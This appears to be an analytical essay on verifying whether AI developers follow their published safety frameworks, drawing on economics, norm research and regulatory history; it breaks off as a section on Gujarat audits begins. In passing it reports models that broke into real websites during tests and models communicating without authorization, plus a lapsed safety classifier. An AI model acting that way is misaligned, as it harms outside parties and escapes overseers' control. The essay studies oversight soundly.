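# Verifying that AI developers follow their stated safety practices when violations can be concealed

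## Stated practices, hidden lapses and the evidence an outsider can have

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish rules for their own conduct, covering which dangerous abilities they test for, which safeguards they run, and what would make them hold a model back. Most of this conduct happens inside the company, on its own computers. Customers, governments, competitors and the public cannot watch it, so they have to judge from indirect evidence whether a developer follows its rules.

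Economists call this situation hidden action, meaning that one party's conduct affects others who cannot observe it directly. The usual example is motor insurance. An insurer pays for crashes but cannot watch its customers drive, so it has to infer how they drive from their claims. Someone judging an AI developer from outside has a similar problem, and most of the evidence they rely on is written by the developer itself. Some people inside the company also have limited information. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the people who implement a developer's rules know things that its board, its senior managers and its employees on other projects do not.

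Some of the secrecy has a good reason. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access close to an employee's, and to let METR publish its conclusions. Members of the public then have to rely on METR's judgement of material they cannot see.

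### What developers publish

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. Homewood and colleagues counted twelve companies with a framework in May 2025. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the latest version Anthropic listed on December 2. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Developers wrote the first frameworks as voluntary policies, and lawmakers have since drawn on them, most directly in California's SB 53, which requires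 large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests and safeguards. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that the model has the same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions) as low, having earlier rated it "very low".

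In a risk report, a developer periodically argues how much risk its models and practices pose across the whole company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under its current policy, assesses models the company ran only internally as well as those on sale, and discusses its security and safeguards along with the models' capabilities.

Anyone who wants to hold a developer to these documents first has to sort their statements by strength. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it *will* publish certain reports. It *expects* to meet its own recommendations on chemical and biological weapons but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets and expressly distinguishes them from hard commitments.

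Some of the firm promises are far easier to check than others. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, which outsiders can check from the publication dates. The February report implemented a version of the policy that took effect on February 24. The second report came out on August 14, the same day as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so the interval was a little under six months. If no third report appears by mid-February 2027, the lapse will be publicly visible. OpenAI made a similar promise in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release.

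Anthropic also promises to maintain its classifiers, programs that read requests and answers as they pass and block those that could help someone build a biological weapon. Anyone with an account can probe the public product and see what gets through. But staff, testers and contractors paid to produce training feedback by conversing with the models use channels that are closed to the public. Outsiders cannot see whether a classifier was running on those channels on a given day.

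A safeguard listed in a developer's report may not have been running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed such a failure in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, its bioweapon classifiers ran on none of the traffic through its human-feedback platforms, about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. Anthropic's February report, published during this period, listed real-time classifiers among its safeguards. An outsider could confirm that the report was published on time but had no way to test that claim.

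Outsiders can therefore check that a company published a report more easily than they can check that the report is complete. Anthropic redacts some material from the public versions of its risk reports and promises to disclose that each redaction exists. Readers can count the disclosed redactions, but only someone with the full text can confirm that there are no others. Anthropic also promises to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, which is of some value because those employees could check.

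### Three gaps between word and deed

A developer whose conduct departs from its published rule may have made an error it is unaware of, may disagree with others about what the rule means, or may be deliberately concealing what it does. People who discuss a lapse in public tend to assume one of these explanations too quickly, although each requires different evidence.

The classifier failure looks like an error unknown to Anthropic. In August Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so the people drafting it had apparently not looked there. System cards have contained smaller errors of the same kind. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described a change to the grading of one test that was not included in the runs behind the published scores. Interviews and signed statements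 do little to uncover such errors, since staff will sincerely affirm something false. Evidence that does not depend on anyone's beliefs is more helpful: a log, a test request sent through the actual channel, or a comparison of two counts that should match, such as the number of conversations on a platform and the number the classifier processed. Anthropic itself inferred from the classifier failure that there was an increased likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us".

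People may agree on what a developer did and still disagree about what its policy required. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contained a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". As Anthropic later acknowledged, a reader could take this to mean doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, or doubling the productivity of researchers, which is a much lower bar. Version 3.1 adopted the first meaning. In 2024 the company reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month interval in its policy, and also described the definition of the interval as ambiguous. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimized" is even more open to interpretation. Homewood and colleagues warn that an outside reviewer faced with wording like this may have to either declare compliance impossible to determine or confirm compliance with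 a requirement that nearly any conduct would satisfy.

The useful evidence in such a dispute is the history of the text and whatever the company wrote about its meaning before the awkward case arose. More logs will not resolve it. Anthropic has a designated officer who makes judgement calls on interpretation, and a dated record of those calls would show whether the company adopted a convenient reading before or after it needed one. One clause in version 3.4 seems likely to need such a record. In it, Anthropic undertakes either to keep its practices in line with the safeguards it has described or to track and report noteworthy deviations. On a generous reading, a safeguard can fail for months without any breach as long as the company eventually reports the failure. A strict reading would count those months as a breach if the company had not noticed the failure, because it could not have been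 tracking it.

Concealment requires somebody in the company to know that practice departs from the rule and to keep others from learning of it. The evidence has to come from a source that this person does not control, such as an employee who talks, documents that a court or regulator compels, records held by another firm, or a test that the company could not predict. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test, so a predictable test is not enough. Homewood and colleagues add that staff who expect a reviewer may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace. An openly marked redaction differs from concealment because the reader at least knows what to ask about, even if the redaction leaves them just as ignorant on the point in question.

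All three can be invisible to an outsider. One can also turn into another over time, since an error becomes concealment once somebody finds it and decides to keep quiet. Whether a company "knew" can be hard to say. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, notes OpenAI's acknowledgement that one of its teams had observed unauthorized communication by its models in late May but that nobody escalated its significance. Some people knew of the event, but those with the authority to act on it perhaps did not, so it is unclear whether this was an unknown error. Whether a lapse is error or concealment depends on who knew what and when, so the office is right to ask Anthropic whether anyone there, or at its partner Irregular, had seen anomalous activity in its own test environments before July 23.

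### Evidence of conduct and evidence of results

Process evidence is evidence about what people and systems did, such as logs, test records and interviews. An outcome signal is an event or result, such as an incident, that is more likely under one kind of conduct than another. For example, a log showing that a classifier ran on a given day is process evidence, while the discovery of a contractor extracting weapons advice from a model would be an outcome signal.

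Homewood and colleagues sort the process evidence open to a reviewer into four tiers. Organisation charts and board minutes show how a company intends to govern itself. Approval emails and request tickets show whether the processes for doing so exist. Staff interviews and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a piece of work from start to finish, show how people use those processes day to day. System logs and test results show what the software did. They also rate how confidential each source is. An organisation chart is easy to hand over but establishes very little about conduct. Logs, walkthroughs and monitoring dashboards establish far more, but are all rated "high" for confidentiality.

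The argument for a compliance review is that an outside party can see the confidential material, check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and give the public a verdict. Anthropic promises to commission one about once a year, covering its main procedural commitments but not "substantive outcomes". A clean verdict would not mean that the rules are good, which is a separate question that Homewood and colleagues call adequacy. The verdict can also be wrong. A reviewer who wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient, and a pass gives the public very little information if the reviewer passes nearly everyone.

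Outcome signals, by contrast, are noisy, but a developer does not always control who learns of them. Even a careful developer can be unlucky, and a careless one can go years without trouble. In the classifier failure, a safeguard was missing for eleven months, but when Anthropic's staff reviewed the contractors' conversations, they found no clearly concerning misuse, so there was no harm that an outsider might have noticed. Other outcomes leave evidence outside the developer's control. If a model breaks into another company's servers, for example, that company has its own logs.

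### How far a piece of evidence should move a belief

The tool for weighing both kinds of evidence is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the developer complied than if it did not. A ratio above 1 favours compliance, a ratio below 1 favours violation, and a ratio of exactly 1 means that the evidence is worthless for this purpose, however dramatic it may be. To update a belief, one turns it into odds and multiplies:

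odds of compliance after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The numbers in the following example are invented and serve only to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose an outsider is 70% confident that a developer follows its safety framework, which gives odds of about 2.33 to 1. In any given year, a complying developer has a 10% chance of a serious incident and a violating one has a 30% chance. Compliers detect and report 80% of their incidents. Violators detect and report 20% of theirs, because they either fail to detect the rest or don't report them.

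The probability of a self-report is then 10% × 80% = 8% for a complier and 30% × 20% = 6% for a violator, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8/6, or 1.33. The odds of compliance rise from 2.33 to 3.11, which is a probability of 3.11/(3.11 + 1), or about 76%. So when a company reports its own serious incident, the outsider's confidence that it complies *rises*. The same steps give the other rows.

| What the outsider learns in one year | Probability under compliance | Probability under violation | Likelihood ratio | Belief in compliance afterwards |
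|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company reports an incident | 8% | 6% | 1.33 | 76% |
| The company reports nothing | 92% | 94% | 0.98 | just under 70% |
| An incident occurs that outsiders would discover in any case | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 44% |

Silence is almost uninformative, because nearly every developer of either type is silent in nearly every year. Even five silent years, if independent, would only lower the belief that the company complies to about 68%. An incident that outsiders would discover anyway has a much larger effect, because its discovery doesn't depend on the company's candour and so reflects the full threefold difference in safety. If outsiders find an incident that the company had the chance to report and did not, the belief falls further, to about 16%, because the probability of this happening is 2% under compliance and 24% under violation (assuming outsiders are equally good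 at finding either type's unreported incidents).

A small change in the assumed reporting rates can reverse the favourable reading of a self-report. Violators in this example have three times as many incidents as compliers, so a self-report is evidence of compliance only if compliers are more than three times as likely to report the incidents they have. Here they are four times as likely. If violators reported 40% of their incidents instead of 20%, a self-report would lower the belief in compliance to about 61%. If both types reported 80%, the probability of a self-report would be 8% for compliers and 24% for violators, and a self-report would lower the belief to 44%, exactly as an independently discovered incident does. Silence would then be weak evidence of compliance and raise the belief to about 74%. An outsider who does not know how candid each type of developer is cannot tell whether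 a disclosure should raise or lower the belief, and a company's reasons for disclosing at all become part of the evidence.

Process evidence can be more informative than quiet years. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reviewer asks for proof that a classifier ran on a random sample of internal traffic, and that 95% of compliers but only 20% of violators could produce it. The likelihood ratio is 4.75, so a pass raises the outsider's confidence that the developer complies from 70% to about 92%, which no realistic run of quiet years would do in this example.

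By this arithmetic, counts of published incidents can also mislead. Among a hundred complying developers and a hundred violating ones, the compliers have on average ten incidents in a year and report eight, while the violators have thirty and report six. A journalist or regulator who ranked the two groups by published incidents would conclude that the violators were safer. The published count depends on how often something goes wrong, how hard the company looks for it, and how willing the company is to report it. The violators' 20% reporting rate might describe a company that notices every incident and hides four-fifths of them, or one that notices only a fifth and reports all of those. The public record would be the same in both cases, though only the first company is concealing anything. An internal ticket about an unpublished incident would distinguish the two.

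The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reasons in a similar way, without the numbers, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a response to Anthropic's August report. He came away with a moderately better view of the company, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. His judgement was conditional on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst, since a company that reports its minor incidents and hides its grave ones would earn the same credit. Mowshowitz was less impressed by Anthropic's confidence that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. In one set of tests, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed these incidents, and added them to its tally, only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past runs.

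## How norms work when violations cannot be seen

A developer that follows its safety framework pays for tests and staff and accepts delays, and hardly anyone outside can confirm that it did. Laws and customers give it some reason to comply anyway, and so may social norms, which are informal rules that people in a group follow partly because of what they expect of one another. Economists, philosophers and sociologists have studied what happens to norms and promises when violations stay hidden. Most of their evidence comes from students in laboratories and from mathematical models, so applying it to companies requires some care.

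### The two expectations behind a norm

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms in terms of two expectations held by those who follow them. The empirical expectation is that enough people in the relevant group follow the norm too. The normative expectation is that enough of those people think everyone should follow it, and perhaps that they will punish anyone who doesn't. How many is "enough" varies from person to person. People's preference for complying depends on these expectations, so someone may drop the norm if either fails.

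In the encyclopedia's example, a large group of thieves moves into a strictly honest community. The residents stop expecting honesty from others and then see no reason to be honest themselves, though they may still think that stealing is wrong. A group can therefore have a norm that few of its members follow. *Observability, Social Proximity, and the Erosion of Norm Compliance*, by Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, compares two communities that disapprove equally of littering. One has clean streets, while the other has litter everywhere, and residents who see it may start to litter too, even though they still disapprove of it.

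When conduct is hidden, an AI developer can still form normative expectations by reading its rivals' safety frameworks and public pledges, where they say what a responsible company should do. To form empirical expectations, it needs to know what they actually do, which it has to guess from their own reports, industry gossip and the occasional violation that comes to light.

Guesses about whether others comply can be too generous, because they miss hidden violations, or too harsh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Suppose that ten AI developers each comply only if they believe that at least seven of the others do. If all ten comply and can see each other doing so, the norm is stable. If conduct is hidden and a false rumour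 persuades each developer that four of the others have stopped, each believes that only five others still comply, so all ten stop and the rumour becomes true.

### What people do when they see violations

In *Social Proximity and the Erosion of Norm Compliance* (2020), Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues tested how much seeing each other's conduct affects what people do. They had 842 students at the University of Pennsylvania make 20 decisions about a charity of their choice. In each round, the student and the charity both started with 100 tokens, worth $10, and the student could give up to 100 tokens to the charity or take up to 100 from it. In separate surveys, most people considered giving appropriate and taking inappropriate, so the researchers treated giving as the norm.

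After the first round, the experimenters put the students into fixed groups of two or four. Some students learned nothing about the others in their group. Some saw everything the others had given or taken so far. A third set saw this and also whether the others had known when Philadelphia's baseball team last won the World Series, a rough sign of being a fellow fan. No student's choice affected another's earnings, so students had no strategic reason to copy each other.

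When students' choices were hidden from each other, their behaviour stayed roughly stable. Over the remaining 19 rounds, the charities received on average 4.9 tokens less per decision than in the first round, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When students saw each other's choices, the drop was 21.9 tokens. For each token that the others had taken on average, a student gave about a quarter of a token less in the next round, while seeing others give had no measurable effect. Students who had begun as givers changed most, going from giving 59 tokens on average to giving 8, while those who had begun as takers hardly changed.

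Among the students who also knew who the fans were, the drop was only 7.5 tokens, because this time good examples had an effect too. In a follow-up with 174 people, Bicchieri and colleagues found that learning how the students had behaved changed what people thought others considered appropriate, but not their own opinion of what was right. So visible violations can damage both expectations that support a norm.

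Secrecy preserved the initial level of compliance rather than improving it, and that level was low. In the hidden condition, 45% of students took money from the charity in the first round and only 19% gave any. Compliance declined when conduct was visible partly because students saw so much taking, although Bicchieri and colleagues also found a substantial decline in groups where takers were initially a minority. The stakes were also small, since in each session the researchers carried out only one randomly chosen decision by one student.

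### Whether ignorance protects a norm

The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued in 1968 that ignorance of violations helps to preserve norms. Groeber and Rauhut (2009), in *Does ignorance promote norm compliance?*, summarise his reasoning that if most violations stay hidden, society seems orderly, and people who believe that others comply are more willing to comply themselves. In Bicchieri's terms, ignorance keeps empirical expectations high. The Pennsylvania experiment fits this quite well. If Popitz is right, an AI developer that discloses a lapse does some harm as well as good, because its rivals learn that safety frameworks are sometimes not followed.

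Groeber and Rauhut object that this leaves out inspectors, who also form beliefs about how much is hidden. They developed a variant of the inspection game, a standard model in which a potential violator and an inspector each try to anticipate the other. In their version there are many potential violators, such as athletes tempted to take drugs, and one inspector. Each person violates the rule if

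moral cost < benefit of violating − (punishment × probability of being caught) − cost of concealment

The moral cost is how much a person minds breaking the rule. It differs between people, and each person knows only their own. Violators choose how much to put into concealment, and the inspector chooses how much to put into detection. The inspector earns a reward for each violator caught, so searching brings more reward when there are more violators.

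Everyone learns what share of people the inspector caught in the last period, but nobody learns the true share of violators. They estimate it with the formula

estimated share = share caught + λ × (1 − share caught)

where λ, which Groeber and Rauhut call suspiciousness, lies between 0 and 1. Someone with λ = 0 believes that the inspector caught everybody, and someone with λ = 1 believes that everyone is guilty. If the inspector caught 10% and λ is 0.2, the estimate is 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 28%.

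If the inspector becomes less suspicious, it expects to find fewer violators, so it spends less on searching and catches fewer. Potential violators see that fewer are caught and, knowing how the inspector earns its money, predict that it will search less. More of them then decide to violate. Groeber and Rauhut prove that, near a stable equilibrium, a small fall in the inspector's suspiciousness never raises the share caught and never lowers the true share of violators.

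Detected violations can fall while actual violations rise, making behaviour appear to improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit and the punishment are both 20, concealment costs 2, and people's moral costs are spread evenly between 0 and 20. If the probability of being caught is 60%, everyone with a moral cost below 20 − 12 − 2 = 6 violates. That is 30% of people, and the inspector catches 18% of all people. If the inspector relaxes and the probability falls to 20%, the cut-off rises to 14, so 70% of people violate but the inspector catches only 14% of all people.

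Groeber and Rauhut also find that hidden violations can give a society more than one stable equilibrium, so two societies with the same rewards and punishments can settle at very different levels of compliance. They illustrate this with doping. Before about 1990, inspectors caught very few athletes, although drug use was systematic in East Germany and elsewhere. Inspectors have since caught more, while actual use has probably fallen. Groeber and Rauhut suggest that press coverage made people more suspicious, which fits their model, but they did not test this explanation.

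The model doesn't refute Popitz, because it leaves out the effect he described. In the model, learning that everybody else cheats can change a person's estimate of how hard the inspector will search, but not how much the person minds cheating, which is fixed. Groeber and Rauhut conclude that weaker inspection outweighs the moral benefit of ignorance, but the model can't show this because it doesn't include that benefit. Experiments are needed to find out which effect is larger, and the answer may well differ between settings.

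The model also assumes that the inspector never accuses an innocent person, but outsiders who judge a developer by its incidents sometimes will. It further assumes that the inspector earns more by catching more violations. Journalists and some regulators have a similar incentive, but a reviewer whom the developer chooses and pays does not, and may search very little even when it strongly suspects a violation.

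Because Popitz's argument is about what peers know and Groeber and Rauhut's is about what inspectors know, a society could in principle get the benefits of both by giving inspectors full access and publishing little. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a little like this, but the public has to trust METR's judgement.

### Promises that can fail through bad luck

A safety framework is also a promise, and after a bad outcome it can be hard to tell whether the developer broke the promise or was unlucky. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) built this difficulty into an experiment that anonymously paired students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, as principal and agent.

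The principal first decided whether to trust the agent. If the principal declined, both received $5. Otherwise, the agent chose whether to make an effort or shirk. An agent who shirked received $14 and left the principal with nothing. An agent who made the effort received $10, and the experimenters then rolled a die for the principal, who received $12 unless it came up 1. A principal who received nothing therefore never learned whether the agent had shirked or the die had come up 1. Selfish agents would always shirk, and principals who foresaw this would never trust them.

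In some sessions the agents could first send the principal a nonbinding written message. In others the principals sent the messages. Charness and Dufwenberg also repeated the experiment with both players paid $7 if the principal chose not to trust the agent, which made trusting less attractive.

| Payment without trust | Messages | Agents who made the effort | Principals who trusted | Pairs with both |
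|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | none | 44% | 56% | 20% |
| $5 each | from the agent | 67% | 74% | 50% |
| $5 each | from the principal | 39% | 67% | 26% |
| $7 each | none | 25% | 23% | 8% |
| $7 each | from the agent | 49% | 47% | 31% |

Messages from agents made a large difference and messages from principals made little, which suggests that the benefit came from agents saying what they themselves would do. Of the 48 agents who said they would make the effort, 38 (79%) did, compared with 14 of the 43 (33%) who sent small talk or nothing. Part of that gap may be selection, since people who already mean to cooperate may be more willing to say so. The comparison between sessions with and without messages doesn't have this problem, because the experimenters decided who could send them.

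On these figures, a principal who has received a promise can be 79% confident that the agent will make the effort. Getting nothing is six times as likely if the agent shirked as if the agent made the effort, so it should lower the principal's confidence to about 39%. The agent more likely than not broke the promise, but a principal who accused every such agent of doing so would be wrong about two times in five.

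Charness and Dufwenberg explain the results by guilt aversion, the idea that people feel guilty when they give someone less than that person expected. Let τ be the agent's estimate of how likely the principal thinks the agent is to make the effort, and γ the agent's sensitivity to guilt. Shirking is then worth 14 − 10γτ to the agent and making the effort is worth 10, so the agent makes the effort if γτ is above 0.4. An agent with γ = 0.5 does so only if it thinks the principal is more than 80% confident that the agent will make the effort. A promise works by raising the principal's confidence, which increases the guilt the agent would feel for shirking.

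When the researchers asked agents how much effort principals had expected, those who had made the effort gave higher answers in every version of the experiment. In the $5 sessions with agents' messages, their answers averaged 73%, compared with 45% for agents who had not made the effort. But the agents answered after choosing, and people who have just cooperated may assume that others expected it.

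Another explanation is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, tested the two explanations against each other, found that changed expectations could not account for the effect of promises, and concluded that people have a preference for keeping promises as such. The difference would matter for safety frameworks if something similar holds in companies. If developers keep promises out of guilt aversion, public cynicism gives them less reason to do so, because a developer that thinks nobody believes its framework would not expect to disappoint anyone by ignoring it. A developer that wants to keep its word for its own sake could still follow its framework despite the cynicism.

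### Lies that only the totals reveal

The researchers in the promise experiment knew what each agent had chosen, but in *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) studied lies that even the experimenter couldn't identify. Students in Zurich rolled a die in private and reported the first number. They received that number in Swiss francs, except that a six paid nothing, so anyone could claim 5 francs without risk. If nobody lied, each number would be reported about equally often. The researchers compared this expected pattern with the reports of 389 first-time participants.

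| Francs claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if everyone is honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Actual reports | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

Nobody gains by falsely claiming 0, so Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi assumed that the 6.4% of participants who claimed it were honest people who had rolled a six. Honest people roll a six one time in six, which puts the honest share at about 6 × 6.4%, or 39%. By a similar calculation, at most 22% would have claimed the maximum whatever they rolled. Participants also claimed 4 more often than a fair die would produce it, so some apparently lied but stopped short of the maximum, which the researchers explain as an attempt to disguise the lie.

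Tripling the payments didn't change this pattern, and neither did a procedure that prevented the experimenters from finding out how much any particular student had taken. But among 111 students who took part twice, the share claiming 4 or 5 francs rose from 52% to 77%. Some of them may have needed the first round to convince themselves that nobody could catch them.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 studies of more than 44,000 people in 47 countries and found surprisingly little lying. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and colleagues attribute this mainly to a wish to be honest and a wish to be seen as honest. The fully anonymous Zurich students lied about as much as the others, which fits less well with the second motive. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that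 people also want to keep a favourable image of themselves.

The wish to seem honest makes the largest lies less common, but it also produces disclosures that look believable because they concede something. A developer that behaved like the students who falsely claimed 4 francs would publish its minor lapses and leave out the worst one. The Zurich researchers could detect the false claims because they knew how often a fair die lands on each number. Nobody knows how many incidents an honest AI developer should have in a year, so developers' reports cannot be checked in the same way.

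### Punishing bad outcomes without knowing their cause

A principal who got nothing in the promise experiment had no way to respond, but companies in the same market deal with each other for years, so they can react to what they see. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter worked out how such reactions can sustain cooperation. Their example is a cartel whose members have agreed to limit production but can't observe how much the others produce. They can see the market price, which falls if someone cheats but also if demand is weak.

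In the model, the cartel's members react only to the price. If it falls below an agreed level, they all produce freely for a fixed number of periods, which costs everyone money, and then go back to the agreement. If this threat is severe enough, nobody cheats. Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak, even though every member can work out that nobody cheated. The members have to go through with them because cheating would be profitable if a fall in price never led to a price war.

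A simplified version of the argument gives a condition for compliance. Let c be what a company saves by breaking a rule for one period. A bad outcome happens with probability p if the company complies and with the higher probability q if it doesn't, and it costs the company a loss L in the next period. The company values next period's money at a fraction δ of this period's. Breaking the rule saves c now and raises the expected loss by δ(q − p)L, so the company complies if

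c ≤ δ(q − p)L

With c = 1, δ = 0.9, p = 0.05 and q = 0.15, the right-hand side is 0.09 × L, so the loss L must be at least about 11 times what the company saves by cheating. A company that always complies still suffers that loss in 5% of periods through bad luck, an average loss of 0.5 per period. The table adds two variations.

| Situation | p | q | Smallest L that works | Average cost of bad luck to a complier, per period |
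|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees all bad outcomes | 5% | 15% | 11.1 | 0.5 |
| Violators hide half of theirs | 5% | 7.5% | 44.4 | 2.0 |
| Investigators clear compliers of four-fifths of theirs | 1% | 15% | 7.9 | 0.07 |

If violators can hide half of their bad outcomes, the punishment has to be four times as large, and compliers also receive it whenever they are unlucky. If violators can hide two-thirds, q falls to 5%, the same as p, and no punishment can deter violations because visible bad outcomes are equally common among compliers and violators. A good investigation allows a smaller punishment that rarely falls on the innocent.

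This approach has the advantage that nobody has to establish a motive. If customers leave after an incident, the developer has a reason to look for errors it doesn't know about, as well as a reason not to cheat. But in Green and Porter's model, all firms see the same price and none can hide it, whereas the public often learns of an AI incident only because the developer reports it. A developer that expects a large loss after each reported incident therefore also has a reason not to report.

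### Voluntary safety commitments in a race

In the second row of the table, a developer that complies loses 2 per period through bad luck, twice what it would save by cheating, so it might reasonably prefer to promise nothing. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies developers that can choose whether to make a commitment. In its model, two developers race for a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed s, but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has won.

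If s is 1.5, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones when the risk of disaster is below about 33%, because their speed makes up for the risk. Above that, both would be better off safe, but an unsafe developer racing a safe one reaches the prize first, so unsafe conduct still spreads when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues concentrate on this range. They also worry that, at low risks, punishing every unsafe developer would slow down work that benefits the racers.

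In Han and colleagues' model of a race between AI developers, each developer can first offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. If a developer commits and then acts unsafely, its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A rival that punishes also slows itself down. Nobody punishes a developer that openly declines to commit. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better. At low risk, most players ended up declining to commit and racing unsafely. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, most committed, kept their word and punished players who broke theirs. At higher risks, most were safe without any commitment. When punishing slowed the punisher considerably, some players who committed and then cheated survived.

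These results depend on the victim or the institution noticing every broken commitment, because the model includes no probability of detection. The effect of imperfect detection can be roughly calculated from the speeds that Han and colleagues use. Their stronger punishment lowers a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which is half the speed of an honest developer. If the rival noticed cheating in only 40% of rounds, the cheat's average speed would be 1.1, still faster than an honest developer. At these values, punishment stops cheats from outrunning honest developers only if at least half of the cheating is detected. When Han and colleagues halved the punishment in the version with an outside institution, which is similar to halving the chance of detection, commitments improved safety less in the middle range.

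The model also depends on players seeing each other's conduct, because they learn by copying more successful rivals. If cheating is secret, others see a company that committed to safety and won. They may copy the commitment without the cheating, or guess that the company cheated and do the same. In addition, a disaster in the model harms only the developer that caused it. The claim that unsafe racing is best for everyone when risk is low therefore ignores people outside the race, whom safety frameworks are largely meant to protect.

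### From students to a few large companies

The experiments on lying and promises involved small sums. *Incentives and cheating* notes that in private die-roll games higher payments have not led to a higher share of lies, and its own experiments tested payments of $1, $5 and $20, among others. This is somewhat reassuring, but these sums are tiny compared with what a developer can gain by releasing a model a month early. Groups can also behave differently from individuals. In die-roll experiments by the economist Andreas Roider and colleagues, all-male and mixed groups lied more than all-female groups, although gender had mattered much less when people decided alone. So even in the laboratory, people's honesty when deciding alone is an uncertain guide to their honesty in groups.

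Companies also divide up the work of keeping a promise. In the promise experiment, the same person wrote the message, felt any guilt and chose whether to make the effort. In an AI company, one team may write the safety framework while an engineer elsewhere, who may not have read it, configures a classifier. Anthropic seems to have broken a promise unknowingly when its classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms, but none of these experiments has a participant who does so. The rules in the experiments are also clear. A student who rolled a two and reported a five couldn't claim to have read the instructions differently, whereas a developer can often claim a different reading of its framework. Guilt and a dislike of lying may restrain deliberate concealment, but they do little about unknown errors, and in a dispute about wording each side may sincerely believe it is right.

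The statistical method that worked in Zurich doesn't work for leading AI developers because there are so few of them. If all 389 people in Zurich had reported honestly, about 65 would have claimed 0 francs. Only 25 did, which is far too few to be chance. If six people report honestly, there is a 33% chance that none of them claims 0, so an observer who sees no such claim learns almost nothing. Comparing six developers' incident reports has the same problem, and their incident rates would differ even if all six were honest. Many observations of the same company would be more useful, such as hundreds of randomly timed checks on whether a safeguard is running.

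Green and Porter's reasoning applies better to AI developers because it is about a few firms that care about future profits and doesn't rely on guilt. It requires bad outcomes that the companies can't hide and somebody willing to impose a large loss after each one.

Bicchieri's empirical expectation may be especially fragile in such a small group. If one of six developers turns out to have ignored its framework, a sixth of the industry has broken the norm, and the others may wonder whether the rest are following it. The Pennsylvania students did take notice of good examples when they knew they had something in common with the people they were watching. AI researchers often know each other and move between companies, so news of a rival's good conduct might reach and influence them. But the students weren't competing with each other, and it is unclear whether an executive who hears that a rival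 delayed a model for safety reasons would want to do the same or would see a chance to get ahead.

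## Pollution audits in Gujarat and the Volkswagen emissions fraud

Pollution regulators have dealt with hidden violations for decades, and in two cases outsiders later measured what companies had actually been emitting. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who filed false readings. In the United States, government laboratories honestly tested Volkswagen diesels and passed them, but the cars emitted many times the legal limit on the road. A compliance review of an AI developer could fail in either way, and changing who pays the reviewer would help prevent only the kind of failure seen in Gujarat.

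### Auditors who depended on the factories

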